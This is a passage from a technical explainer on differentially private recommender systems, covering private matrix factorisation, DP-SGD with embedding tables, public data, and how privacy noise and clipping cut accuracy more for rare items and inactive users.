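3. The program updates each user's predictions with that pattern and her own exact errors, without noise.

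The noise in each cell has standard deviation

σ = L² √(64 T ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where *T* is the number of rounds and *L* limits the size of one user's row of ratings (the square root of the sum of their squares). At ε = 1, with ten rounds and a δ of one in a million, σ is about 94 L².

The table's size also matters, because the strongest pattern in a table of pure noise grows with the number of films. For *n* films, its strength is roughly 2σ√n. With 400 films, this is about 3,800 L², as much as 3,800 users would contribute if they all had the maximum influence and exactly the same taste. Several hundred thousand real users can easily outweigh it. At ε = 0.1, the noise is ten times stronger, and a service with 70,000 users may extract a pattern that is largely random.

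Jain and colleagues tested the method on one synthetic dataset and four real ones. One real dataset held ratings of 100 jokes by about 73,000 people. The other three held ratings of the 400 most rated items in MovieLens 10M (about 70,000 users), the Netflix data (about 474,000) and a Yahoo music dataset (about 995,000). Except with the jokes, they kept at most 80 ratings per person. For ε between 0.1 and 5, the method's errors were very close to those of a non-private system and almost always well below those of two other private methods, one of them by Mironov and McSherry.

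These results are encouraging, but the choice of data favoured the private method. Jain and colleagues expected accurate predictions only when users greatly outnumber items, so they kept only the most popular items and left out films that few people had rated. They also tuned the number of rounds and another setting by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that best predicted held-out ratings. A real operator would have to spend some of the privacy budget on this tuning or do it with public data.

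The size of the film-by-film table is a practical problem. For the 17,770 films in the full Netflix data, it would have about 316 million cells, all of which need noise. Jain and colleagues avoided storing the table by using Oja's algorithm, which finds the strongest pattern through repeated multiplications. Each multiplication needs only one noisy number per film, and they saw no loss of accuracy.

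### Private alternating least squares

Chien and colleagues replaced the layers with alternating least squares. This algorithm holds the film vectors fixed and uses an exact formula to find the best vector for each user, then holds the user vectors fixed and uses the same formula to find the best vector for each film, and repeats. Their private version is called DPALS.

1. **Limit the ratings.** The program keeps at most *k* ratings from each user for learning about films. It favours rarely rated films when choosing which to keep.
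2. **Solve for the users.** It computes each user's vector from the current film vectors and her own ratings, without noise.
3. **Clip the user vectors.** It shortens any vector longer than a fixed limit Γ, and also limits the size of each rating.
4. **Add up statistics for each film.** If user *i* has vector *uᵢ* and gave film *j* the rating *mᵢⱼ*, the program computes Aⱼ = Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ and bⱼ = Σ mᵢⱼuᵢ over the people who rated the film. It then adds Gaussian noise to both.
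5. **Solve for the films.** The new film vector is vⱼ = (Aⱼ + λI)⁻¹ bⱼ, where λ is a constant that keeps vectors from growing too large and I is the identity matrix.
6. **Repeat.** The program returns to step 2 with the new film vectors.

At the end, the program computes each user's vector once more from her exact ratings, as joint differential privacy allows.

The amount of noise depends on how many sums one person can affect. She contributes to at most *k* films in each of *T* rounds, so the noise grows with √(kT). For a specific formula, the privacy analysis by Krichene, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Task Differential Privacy Under Distribution Skew*, is convenient because it covers the same kind of noisy sums. It implies that, for ε up to ln(1/δ), it is enough to set

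σ = √(8 k T ln(1/δ)) / ε.

This σ is the standard deviation of the noise divided by the most that one rating can add to a sum. The standard deviation is σΓ² for the noise in Aⱼ and σΓ times the largest allowed rating for the noise in bⱼ.

With 50 ratings per user, two rounds, ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million, σ is about 105. (A modern privacy accountant would reduce it to about 60.) Suppose each vector is a single number, the limit Γ is 1, ratings lie between −1 and 1, and λ is negligible. A film with 10,000 ratings might have A = 10,000 and b = 8,000, so its value is b / A = 0.8. If the noise adds 105 to b and subtracts 105 from A, the value barely changes, to 8,105 / 9,895 = 0.82.

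For a film with 100 ratings and the same true value, A is 100 and b is 80. The same noise changes the result from 0.8 to 185 / −5 = −37. A is a sum of squares and can't be negative, so the program corrects impossible values of A before solving. This prevents absurd results but can't recover the information lost to the noise.

The formula also shows why the limit *k* is hard to choose. Raising it from 50 to 200 doubles the noise on every film. This would be worthwhile if everyone had rated 200 films, because each film would have four times as many ratings. If only a few people have rated more than 50, most films get the extra noise but few extra ratings.

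### Why fewer rounds are better

In ordinary training, more rounds make the model more accurate, at least up to a point. In private training, each round uses some of the privacy budget, so an operator who runs more rounds has to add more noise in each one to keep the same total ε.

Chien and colleagues got their best private results with one to three rounds, while their non-private model used 15. In the example above, going from two rounds to 15 would raise σ from 105 to about 288. Later rounds usually make small corrections, which the extra noise can easily exceed.

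Alternating least squares suits this situation because a single round finds the best film vectors for the current user vectors. Frank-Wolfe adds only one pattern of taste per round, so a model with 20 patterns needs at least 20 rounds. Jain and colleagues tried 5 to 50 rounds for their private version and used 400 for the non-private one.

The film-by-film table puts Frank-Wolfe at a further disadvantage because it has noise for every pair of films, including the many pairs that hardly anyone has rated together. DPALS has separate sums for each film, so adding a film to the catalogue doesn't directly add noise to the others.

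In a test on the 400 most rated films in MovieLens 10M, DPALS needed only 16,000 of the 69,692 users (23%) to match the error that Frank-Wolfe reached with all of them. Chien and colleagues also tested DPALS on larger catalogues, and they describe it as significantly more accurate than earlier methods and potentially the first practical private model of its kind.

In 2023, *Differentially Private Matrix Completion Through Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* introduced a method that is more scalable than earlier ones and, in theory, needs far less data to reach the same accuracy. Its proof also drops earlier work's unrealistic assumption that the algorithm receives a fresh sample of ratings in each round. Krichene and colleagues kept the noisy sums but divided each user's privacy budget unevenly among films, and achieved the best results at the time on two standard benchmarks.

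### More users, more items

The theory gives some idea of how these costs change with the size of a service. Jain and colleagues work through an idealised case with a single pattern of taste, in which each of *m* users rates about √n of the *n* films. Apart from constants and logarithms, their limit on the average squared error is

√n / (mε)^(2/5).

Doubling the number of users reduces this limit by 24%, and quadrupling the catalogue doubles it. To keep the error small as the catalogue grows, the number of users has to grow faster than n^(5/4). Ten times as many films then require about 18 times as many users, rather than the ten times that would be enough without privacy.

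Adding users improves accuracy because each person's share of the total shrinks, while the noise needed to hide one person stays the same. Adding films reduces accuracy because there is more to learn and to protect. If the same number of users rate 50 films each, the average film gets far fewer ratings in a catalogue of 40,000 than in one of 400.

The analysis by Krichene and colleagues gives a steeper relationship for a single step of learning, in which the user vectors are already fixed and the program solves for the films with noisy sums. If every film gets an equal share of the budget, the limit on the extra squared error per rating is proportional to

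k / (εn)²,

where *n* now stands for the number of people who rated the film. Twice as many raters reduce the extra error to a quarter, and half the ε makes it four times as large. The limit also grows with the length of the vectors, so a private model may do better with shorter ones.

The two formulas differ so much because the first covers the whole training process from scratch and the second covers only one part of it. Both give upper limits on the error, and real errors can be much smaller. Both also multiply the number of people by ε, so a service with 70 million users at ε = 0.01 could lose about as much accuracy to noise as a research dataset with 70,000 users at ε = 10, if they had the same catalogue and similar users.

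Experiments on public datasets may therefore considerably overstate how much accuracy a large service with a small catalogue would lose by adding differential privacy. This may not apply to a video site where people upload thousands of clips an hour, because most clips have few viewers however many people use the site, and every new clip starts with none.

This also explains why published findings on the loss of accuracy seem to disagree. In 2018, Jain and colleagues found private accuracy very close to non-private accuracy, but their result covers only the most popular items. In 2023, after several better algorithms had appeared, Curmei, Krichene and colleagues wrote in *Private Matrix Factorization with Public Item Features* that a large gap remained. They were considering models that also have to represent rare items, and they traced the loss mostly to noise in those items' vectors.

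### Training neural recommenders with DP-SGD

Alternating least squares works only for models with an exact formula for each half of the problem, which neural networks lack. Engineers train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly computes how to change the model's numbers to fit a small batch of examples better, then moves them slightly in that direction. *How Private is DP-SGD?* (2024) sets out the steps of the private version, DP-SGD.

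1. The program draws a batch of examples from the training data.
2. It computes a separate gradient *g* for each example.
3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length *C* by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖). If *C* is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. It adds the clipped gradients together and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry.
5. It divides by the batch size, updates the model and starts again with another batch.

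Clipping ensures that no example can change the sum by more than *C*, so the noise can hide whether any one example was included. Clipping also distorts what the model learns, because it reduces the influence of examples with large gradients, which are often the ones the model predicts worst.

A privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss over thousands of training steps. The total is smaller if an observer can't tell which steps used a given example, so the sampling method matters. In Poisson subsampling, the program decides independently for each example whether to include it in a batch. Many programs instead shuffle the data and go through it in order, which is faster. *How Private is DP-SGD?* found that shuffling can cause significantly more privacy loss than Poisson subsampling when the noise is low. A recommender that shuffles its data but calculates ε as if it had used Poisson subsampling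 may therefore be less private than its stated ε implies.

Recommenders pose a particular difficulty for DP-SGD because most of their parameters are in embedding tables. An embedding table holds one vector for each possible value of a feature, such as each film, director or postcode. Language models have similar tables, with a vector for each word or piece of a word.

An example that involves one film uses only that film's row of the table, so its gradient is zero in all the other rows. *Differentially Private Optimization with Sparse Gradients* (2024) notes that companies widely use processors designed to exploit these zeros. DP-SGD adds noise to every row, which removes this benefit. It can't skip the rows with zero gradients, because the pattern of zeros reveals private information, as it does in federated learning.

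A service might have a million items, each represented by a vector of 64 numbers, and train on batches of 1,000 examples that each involve one item. Ordinary training would update at most 64,000 of these numbers per step, while DP-SGD would update all 64 million.

The noise also reduces accuracy. Suppose σ and *C* are both 1. After division by the batch size, the noise in each number has a standard deviation of 0.001. Over 64 million numbers, the noise vector has a length of 0.001 × √64,000,000 = 8, while the average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 1. Training can still succeed because the noise points in a new random direction at each step, while the gradients tend to point in similar directions. But most items appear in few batches, and every step adds noise to their vectors.

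*Sparsity-Preserving Differentially Private Training of Large Embedding Models* (2023) proposes two ways to restore some of the zeros. The first, DP-FEST, selects rows before training and adds noise only to those. If the service above selected 10,000 items, the length of the noise would fall from 8 to 0.8, and each step would update 640,000 numbers. The second selects rows again for each batch, based on a noisy count of the examples' contributions to each row. Any selection that depends on private data must itself be private, so it uses part of the privacy budget.

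In tests on recommenders and on language models with more than 30 million parameters in their embedding tables, both methods made the gradients much smaller with little loss of overall accuracy. However, overall accuracy can stay high even when recommendations for unpopular items suffer. DP-FEST uses private data to train only the selected rows of the table, so if few people want an item outside those rows, the average will hardly change.

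Theoretical work supports this. For gradients with few nonzero entries, *Differentially Private Optimization with Sparse Gradients* proves smaller upper bounds on the error of private training than earlier analyses gave for gradients in general. Some of the accuracy that recommenders lose with DP-SGD is therefore due to the standard algorithm rather than the privacy guarantee itself.

### Using public data

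An operator can also lose less accuracy by learning as much as possible from data that needs no protection. A film's genre, director and cast are public, so using them requires no noise and uses none of the privacy budget.

Curmei and colleagues add this information to DPALS by factorising two tables at once, the private table of ratings and a public table of item features, using the same film vectors for both. In effect, each feature becomes an imaginary user. "Comedy", for example, is a user who has watched every comedy and nothing else. Imaginary users contribute to the sums Aⱼ and bⱼ just as real users do, but their contributions need no noise.

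Take the earlier film with 100 ratings, where A was 100 and b was 80. Suppose its public features suggest a value of 0.7, so the system adds 2,000 to A and 1,400 to b. Without noise, the film's value would be 1,480 / 2,100 = 0.70. If noise raises one sum by 105 and lowers the other by 105, the value moves only to 0.62 or 0.79, whereas the same noise made the earlier result meaningless. But the film's own ratings account for less than 5% of A, so the system treats it much like any other film with the same genre and director.

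The operator controls this balance with a weight on the public table. Curmei and colleagues found that public features significantly narrowed the gap between private and non-private accuracy, and helped most when ε was small. As ε falls, the best model relies less on what people watched and more on item descriptions, so it gradually changes from collaborative filtering to recommending items similar to those the user already likes.

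The public table can also hold other data, such as item similarities learned from public sources. It doesn't have to resemble the private data, which is an advantage over many other ways of using public data in private training. For example, a list of film directors looks nothing like a table of ratings, but it still indicates which films are alike.

A common approach for neural networks is to train on public data first and then adjust the model on private data with DP-SGD. Curmei and colleagues note that this works well for text and images, where public data are plentiful. A recommender built on a language model could also benefit, since it would learn about many films from public text before it processed anyone's private history.

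Some people choose to publish their ratings. In *Controlling privacy in recommender systems* (2014), Xin and Jaakkola proposed dividing users into a small public group, who share their preferences openly, and a large private group. They showed, in theory and in experiments, that a moderate number of public users is enough for reasonable accuracy even if the system learns nothing from the private ones.

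However, volunteers may have different tastes from everyone else. If they mostly watch popular films, the system will learn little about obscure ones, even if many private users love them. Published ratings can also help an attacker, as they did in the attacks on the Netflix data and on related-items lists.

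## Why does the noise hurt some users and items more than others?

Privacy noise has to hide any one person's data, so its size depends on how much one person can contribute, not on how many people there are. A popular film and an obscure one therefore receive the same noise, but the obscure film has far fewer ratings to outweigh it. Clipping adds a second disadvantage, because it cuts most from the examples the model predicts worst. In early experiments on classifiers, these effects produced large gaps between groups. In later experiments, careful training narrowed the gaps and sometimes removed them.

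### The same noise on a smaller total

Suppose a service adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 50 to the sum of each film's ratings, then divides by the number of ratings. For a film with 10,000 ratings, the noise typically shifts the average by 50 / 10,000 = 0.005 stars. For a film with 100 ratings, it shifts the average by 0.5 stars, which can make a mediocre film look like a good one.

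Obscure films have less reliable averages even without differential privacy, because their raters are a small sample of the people who might watch them. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 star, the sampling error for *n* ratings is 1/√n and the error from the noise is 50/n. The combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Ratings | Sampling error | Error from noise | Combined error |
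|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| 2,500 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.51 |

Without privacy, the error for the film with 100 ratings is 10 times the error for the film with 10,000. With privacy, it is about 46 times as large. The noise widens the gap because its error grows faster than the sampling error as the number of ratings falls. Below 2,500 ratings, the error from the noise is larger than the sampling error. Doubling ε would halve the noise and lower that threshold to 625 ratings.

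Noise also obscures unusual tastes more than common ones, for the same reason. If only 100 users share a taste, the model has to learn it from their contributions alone, under noise that would matter little for a taste shared by 10,000. An operator can move some of the privacy budget from popular films to rare ones, but there must still be enough total noise to hide every user, including those who watch only rare films.

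### How errors in items reach users

Noise in a film's vector makes predictions for that film less accurate. In private alternating least squares, it also distorts the vectors of the people who rated the film, which affects all their recommendations.

Take the simplest case, where every vector is a single number. Dev has rated four obscure films whose true value is 1, and gave each a score of 0.8 on a scale centred on zero. His own value should therefore be 0.8. Suppose noise changes the films' values to 1.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5, which are still correct on average. The least-squares formula multiplies each score by the film's value, adds up the results, and divides by the sum of the squared values:

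0.8 × (1.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 + 0.5) / (2.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 + 0.25) = 3.2 / 5 = 0.64.

The system now underestimates how strongly Dev feels. If a popular film has an accurate value of 1, the system predicts a score of 0.64 for him instead of 0.80, so noise in the values of obscure films has worsened a prediction about a popular one. Ben has rated four popular films whose values are off by only 0.005, so his own value stays at 0.80.

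Rating a larger number of obscure films wouldn't solve Dev's problem. With 400 films and the same pattern of errors, both sums would be 100 times larger and the answer would still be 0.64. An operator that knows how much noise it added could correct for the average shrinkage, but not for the remaining random error. That error is greatest for people with short histories, which is one reason to expect a gap between active and inactive users.

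### What clipping removes

Clipping affects unusual examples most because they tend to have longer gradients. In matrix factorisation, the gradient for a film's vector is proportional to the prediction error multiplied by the user's vector. For the same user, an error of 2 stars therefore produces a gradient four times as long as an error of half a star. If the clipping limit equals the length of the shorter gradient, both ratings have the same influence, and the model learns less from the rating with the larger error than it would without clipping.

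Suppose a batch contains 95 typical examples, whose gradients have length 1 and all point in the same direction, and five unusual examples, whose gradients have length 10 and all point in another direction, at right angles to the first. Without clipping, the batch moves the model 95 units in the typical direction and 50 in the unusual one. Clipping each gradient to a maximum length of 1 reduces the 50 to 5, so the angle between the step and the typical direction falls from 28 degrees to 3. This error is systematic, so it recurs across batches instead of cancelling out.

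What the privacy guarantee protects determines which users lose the most influence to clipping. The program clips the gradient for each rating under interaction-level privacy, and the gradient for a person's whole history under user-level privacy. Suppose every film adds a gradient of length 1 to its own row of the table. A person's total gradient then has length √10, about 3.2, for ten films and 31.6 for 1,000 films. Under user-level privacy, a limit of 3.2 leaves the ratings of the person with ten films at full weight but cuts each rating from the person with 1,000 films to about a tenth of its weight. If most of a rare film's viewers are heavy users, the system also loses much of its information about that film.

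### The first experiments

*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) showed that private training can reduce accuracy much more for small groups. It compared classifiers trained with and without DP-SGD on unbalanced data. One classifier predicted gender and was trained on 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. Another classified tweets as positive or negative and was trained on 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. In both tests, DP-SGD reduced accuracy more for the smaller group.

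Researchers studied the causes with MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They reduced the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 images of every other digit. At ε = 6.23, accuracy on the 2s fell only from 99% to 98%, but accuracy on the 8s fell by 20 percentage points.

| Training method | Accuracy on the 8s |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97% |
| Clipping without noise | 93% |
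| Noise without clipping | 93% |
| Both, as in DP-SGD | 77% |

Clipping and noise each lowered accuracy by 4 points alone, but by 20 together. A random batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, so the model depended heavily on their gradients. Without clipping, those gradients were long enough to outweigh the noise. Clipping cut them to length 1, about the size of the noise in each parameter. After 60 passes through the data, the 8s still had an average gradient of length 110 before clipping, so the model was far from fitting them. Longer training didn't close the accuracy gap, and larger batches narrowed it but also raised ε.

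Group size did not fully explain the differences in accuracy. In a test on photographs of plants and animals, the private model did well on reptiles although the training data contained relatively few of them.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also trained a model to predict the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users, a task that resembles predicting the next film someone will watch. The private model tended to predict very common words. It was less accurate than the ordinary model for people who used 500 to 1,000 different words, and more accurate for people with extremely small vocabularies. The privacy guarantee in this test was weak, because ε exceeded their intended limit of 10.

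### Separating clipping from noise

Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, worked out how much each part of DP-SGD adds to a group's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. For a single training step, they split the extra loss into a clipping term and a noise term. The clipping term depends mainly on the length of the group's gradients. The noise term for group *a* is proportional to

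η² · C²σ² · Tr(Hₐ),

where η is the step size, Cσ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Tr(Hₐ) measures how sharply the group's loss curves. If two groups both start at their lowest loss, the same random push raises the loss four times as much for a group with four times the curvature. Curvature tends to be high for people the model can barely classify, because a small change in the model can reverse its answer.

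In their experiments, group size mattered less than these two factors. The arithmetic for films seems to conflict with this because it describes a different kind of model. A classifier uses the same parameters for everyone, so a small group benefits from what the model learns from a large one. In basic matrix factorisation, only the people who rated a film help to train its vector, so the number of raters should matter more for a film than group size does in a classifier.

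Tran and colleagues also found that larger inputs tend to produce longer gradients and higher curvature. In a recommender built as an autoencoder, the input is a vector of the user's history, with a 1 for each film she liked. The vector's length is the square root of the number of films she liked, so heavy users have the largest inputs and may lose more accuracy unless the program first rescales every vector to the same length.

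The smaller or worse-served group doesn't always lose more accuracy. In one test on census data, *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) found that private training reduced accuracy more for men than for women, although the ordinary model was less accurate for women. The choice of private method also matters. *SoK* (2023), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, cites a study that found smaller gaps with PATE than with DP-SGD at similar privacy levels. PATE trains many separate "teacher" models and combines their answers with noise.

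Clipping shortens each training step and also changes its direction. In *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022) tested these two effects separately by training models without noise on MNIST data that again had few 8s. Accuracy on the 8s was 93.5% when they only shortened the steps and 84.1% when they only changed the direction. They concluded that the change of direction is the main cause of unequal losses.

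Their remedy multiplies all the gradients in a batch by the same factor, which preserves the direction of the step, and then clips only those that are still too long. At ε = 5.9, ordinary DP-SGD reduced accuracy on the 8s from 84.3% to 26.3%, and on the 2s from 98.0% to 89.0%. With the remedy, accuracy was 65.5% on the 8s and 92.0% on the 2s, so the 8s still lost about 19 points, compared with 6 for the 2s.

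Esipova and colleagues consider noise less harmful because it has no preferred direction and tends to cancel out over many steps. But noise that averages zero can still do harm, because moving away from the lowest point in any direction raises the loss. Noise also needs many steps to cancel out, and private alternating least squares works best with one to three rounds. So noise is probably a larger part of the problem in matrix factorisation than in these image experiments.

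Theorists still attribute unequal losses to several causes. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives limits on a private model's error for each group and traces the differences between groups to clipping, unequal amounts of data, and the strength of each group's distinguishing features.

### Better training can narrow the gap

In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) found that an accurate private model need not have larger accuracy gaps between groups than a non-private one. They trained a model on 14 million public images of everyday things, then used DP-SGD to adapt it to chest X-rays. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it.

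On one collection of 377,000 X-rays, the private model's AUC was 79.5% at ε = 8, compared with 81.1% for the same model without privacy. Berrada and colleagues divided the patients by age, sex and race, and repeated the training 20 times. The gaps between subgroups and the whole population were sometimes larger and sometimes smaller with privacy than without it, and the average difference was close to zero. The differences varied more for small subgroups.

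Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also started from a model trained on public images in their tests on faces and species, so that can't fully explain why their results differ from those of Berrada and colleagues. But they used batches of 32 to 256 images, and they completed only one full run on the species data, after brief trials of other settings, because it took about four days. Berrada and colleagues tuned the noise level carefully and used much larger batches, of 262,144 images in one experiment. Their X-ray subgroups may also have been easier to classify accurately than a group with 500 training images.

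Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested how reliably tuning helps. They trained classifiers on six datasets at ε = 5, with up to 384 combinations of settings such as batch size and learning rate. When they reused the best settings from training without privacy, privacy significantly widened the accuracy gap on four datasets. Choosing the settings that gave the private model the best accuracy narrowed the gap on three datasets, but eliminated the gap that privacy had added on only one.

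The results also depended on the measure. On a dataset about income, privacy widened the gap between men and women in accuracy but not in AUC. Berrada and colleagues used only AUC to report gaps, so their private X-ray models might still have larger gaps in the share of correct diagnoses. Demelius and colleagues also tested the remedy that preserves the direction of each step. After tuning, it narrowed the accuracy gap more than ordinary DP-SGD on only two of the six datasets.

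Tuning is still worthwhile because it raised overall accuracy on all six datasets and made the size of the gap more predictable, but it uses some of the privacy budget.

These findings probably apply only partly to recommenders. Poor tuning can make the accuracy loss from privacy look larger and less equal than it needs to be, so an experiment that reuses settings from a non-private recommender may exaggerate the gaps. The benefit of training on public data first is harder to reproduce. A model trained on everyday photographs has already learned to detect edges and shapes, which help it interpret every patient's X-ray, but public photographs don't show who will enjoy an obscure film.

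Public descriptions of films can supply some of that information, so recommenders that use them may come closer to the X-ray results. But if a film appeals to an unexpected audience, the system has to learn this from the film's few viewers, and the noise hides much of the information in their data. Berrada and colleagues caution that a group may need a minimum size before private training can serve it as well as ordinary training does. Many items in a large catalogue have very small audiences, which may fall below that minimum.

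### Privacy as a kind of fairness

In theory, privacy and fairness can be closely related. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, define fairness as treating similar people similarly. Their system M chooses an outcome for each person at random, with probabilities that depend on the person. The definition needs a number d(x, y) for how different two people *x* and *y* are for the task at hand. In one version, M is fair if, for every outcome *a*,

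Pr[M(x) = a] ≤ e^d(x, y) · Pr[M(y) = a].

For example, suppose a site shows a well-paid job to one applicant with probability 50%, and a second applicant is at distance 0.1 from the first. The site must then show the job to the second applicant with probability at least 45.2%.

If *x* and *y* are datasets instead of people, and the distance between them is ε times the number of records that differ, this definition becomes differential privacy with δ = 0. Both definitions limit how much a small change in the input can change the output, so Dwork and colleagues could use techniques from privacy research to design fair systems.

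A private recommender can still be unfair, for example by giving Ana much better suggestions than Dev. Differential privacy compares the results of training on two datasets, while fairness compares how one trained system treats two people. Someone also has to choose the distances between people, which Dwork and colleagues regard as one of the hardest parts of their approach. If the operator decides that fans of blockbusters and fans of silent films are far apart, the fairness definition allows the recommender to treat them very differently.

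### When privacy rules out exact fairness

Equal treatment of groups can conflict with privacy. In *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) studied classifiers that must make errors at the same rate in two groups. One such requirement is equal opportunity, which means that people who deserve a "yes" are equally likely to get one in both groups. Their best-known result, summarised in *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021), is that no classifier can satisfy both equal opportunity and differential privacy with δ = 0 while being more accurate than one that gives everybody the same answer.

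In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Agarwal found a gap in the original proof and proved a stronger theorem in three steps.

1. With δ = 0, changing one record can multiply the probability of an output by at most e^ε, and it can't turn a positive probability into zero. By changing one record after another, we can turn any dataset into any other. Every classifier that the program might produce from one dataset is therefore possible from all of them.
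2. If the program guarantees that its output is always fair, every classifier it might produce has to be fair for every population.
3. Suppose one of these classifiers doesn't give everybody the same answer. Then it says "no" to some person in one group and "yes" to some person in the other. Imagine a population made up of people who look like these two, in which nearly everyone who gets a "no" deserved a "yes" and nearly everyone who gets a "yes" deserved a "no". The classifier is unfair to the first group there, which contradicts step 2.

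This leaves only classifiers that give everybody the same answer. The theorem holds for any finite ε, even one so large that it offers almost no privacy protection. It also covers approximate fairness, because the classifier in step 3 is extremely unfair.

Requiring approximate fairness with high probability, rather than with certainty, avoids this conflict. A private program must have some chance of producing an unfair classifier, but that chance can be tiny. Suppose a program uses the exponential mechanism to choose between a fair classifier and an unfair one, and scores them so that one person's data can change each score by at most 1. If the fair classifier scores 100 points higher and ε = 1, the program is e^50 (about 5 × 10^21) times as likely to choose it. Cummings and colleagues proved that a private program can learn an accurate classifier that is approximately fair with high probability,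 and gave an efficient algorithm for this.

Allowing δ above zero also avoids the theorem. An output with a very small probability on one dataset can then have zero probability on another, so step 1 fails. In *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2018) designed two algorithms that combine differential privacy with equalised odds, which requires equal rates of both kinds of error. According to *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens*, these algorithms don't contradict the theorem because they use this weaker form of privacy. Agarwal suggests that we might also avoid the theorem by considering only realistic populations, which would exclude artificial ones like the population in step 3.

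Exact fairness can severely limit accuracy even without privacy. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proves that, for some populations, exact equal opportunity alone prevents a classifier from being more accurate than one that gives everyone the same answer. In contrast, *Improving Fairness and Privacy in Selection Problems* (2020) shows that, in one setting, an algorithm that selects people can be both private and perfectly fair.

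The theorem therefore has little bearing on the gaps that researchers measure in recommenders. Private recommenders usually add Gaussian noise, which requires δ above zero, and a service could accept a small difference in NDCG between two groups. No result here rules out a private recommender with a small gap between user groups, but the service would need enough ratings of the films that each group likes.

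## Do less active users lose more, and can re-ranking repair it?

In the most direct test so far, the proportional drop in recommendation accuracy from private training was two to four times as large for inactive users as for active users. Re-ranking the recommendations narrowed the gap, but partly by making active users' recommendations worse. The re-ranking method also uses private data without adding noise, so the privacy guarantee doesn't cover the lists users receive.

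### Active and inactive shoppers

In *Fairness-aware Differentially Private Collaborative Filtering* (2023), Yang, Ge and colleagues trained recommenders with and without DP-SGD on four shopping datasets. Two contain Amazon reviews, one of groceries and one of beauty products. The other two contain a month of clicks on Etsy, one in Home & Living and one in Craft Supplies & Tools. Each dataset has between 4,488 and 22,363 users, with an average of about 9 to 36 interactions per user. The researchers classed the most active 20% of users as active and the rest as inactive.

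The table shows each group's NDCG as a percentage for two models, first without privacy and then at ε = 1. BPR-MF is matrix factorisation trained to score the items a user chose above those she didn't. NeuMF combines matrix factorisation with a neural network.

| Data and model | Active users | Inactive users | Gap | Gap widens by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home & Living, BPR-MF | 15.17 → 14.44 | 10.73 → 9.15 | 4.44 → 5.29 | 19% |
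| Home & Living, NeuMF | 17.36 → 16.64 | 11.12 → 9.82 | 6.24 → 6.82 | 9% |
| Craft Supplies, BPR-MF | 16.51 → 15.75 | 11.72 → 10.00 | 4.79 → 5.75 | 20% |
| Craft Supplies, NeuMF | 19.12 → 18.35 | 12.37 → 10.93 | 6.75 → 7.42 | 10% |
| Grocery, BPR-MF | 14.24 → 13.57 | 9.80 → 8.12 | 4.44 → 5.45 | 23% |
| Grocery, NeuMF | 16.66 → 15.98 | 10.23 → 9.03 | 6.43 → 6.95 | 8% |
| Beauty, BPR-MF | 13.66 → 13.16 | 9.63 → 8.22 | 4.03 → 4.94 | 23% |
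| Beauty, NeuMF | 16.27 → 15.28 | 10.21 → 8.90 | 6.06 → 6.38 | 5% |

With private training, inactive users lost 12–17% of their NDCG, compared with 4–6% for active users. Inactive users lost more in all eight comparisons, but the size of the effect is less certain. Yang and colleagues write that private training widened the gap by 15–20%, but their reported group scores give 19–23% for BPR-MF and only 5–10% for NeuMF.

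Some of the printed gaps also don't match the group scores beside them. For NeuMF on the beauty data, the printed gap rises from 5.05 without privacy to 7.03 at ε = 10, a 39% increase, but the gaps calculated from the group scores are 6.06 and 6.01, almost no change.

With BPR-MF, most of the widening had already happened at ε = 10. On Home & Living, the gap was 4.44 without privacy, 5.26 at ε = 10 and 5.29 at ε = 1. Clipping may explain this, because DP-SGD clips gradients however large ε is. If so, a service couldn't close the gap just by accepting weaker privacy.

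Noise in the users' own vectors probably contributes too. In matrix factorisation, only a user's own interactions train her vector, but DP-SGD adds noise to it at every step. A user with 50 interactions supplies ten times as many useful updates as a user with five, but both vectors receive the same noise. Joint differential privacy would let the operator avoid this noise by computing each user's vector from her exact history, as private alternating least squares does. Yang and colleagues did not test a model of that kind, so their results may overstate how much accuracy less active users must lose.

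The experiment used interaction-level privacy. A Home & Living user has about 15 interactions on average, so ε = 1 per interaction amounts to only about ε = 15 for the user's whole history. The guarantee is weaker for active users, who have more interactions, so inactive users received more privacy as well as less accuracy. Under user-level privacy, clipping would remove more from active users, and the accuracy gap between the two groups might change differently.

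The Amazon data also leave out anyone with fewer than five reviews, so the comparison excludes the least active customers, who might lose the most.

### How DP-Fair works

Yang and colleagues propose a remedy called DP-Fair, which changes both the training and the finished lists.

1. **Clip users and items separately.** For each training example, the program clips the gradient for the user's vector and the gradient for the item vectors separately, and adds noise to each.
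2. **Make long lists.** The trained model picks the 20 items with the highest predicted scores for each user.
3. **Choose ten items from each list.** A solver picks the ten-item lists with the highest total predicted score, subject to a cap on the accuracy gap between active and inactive users.

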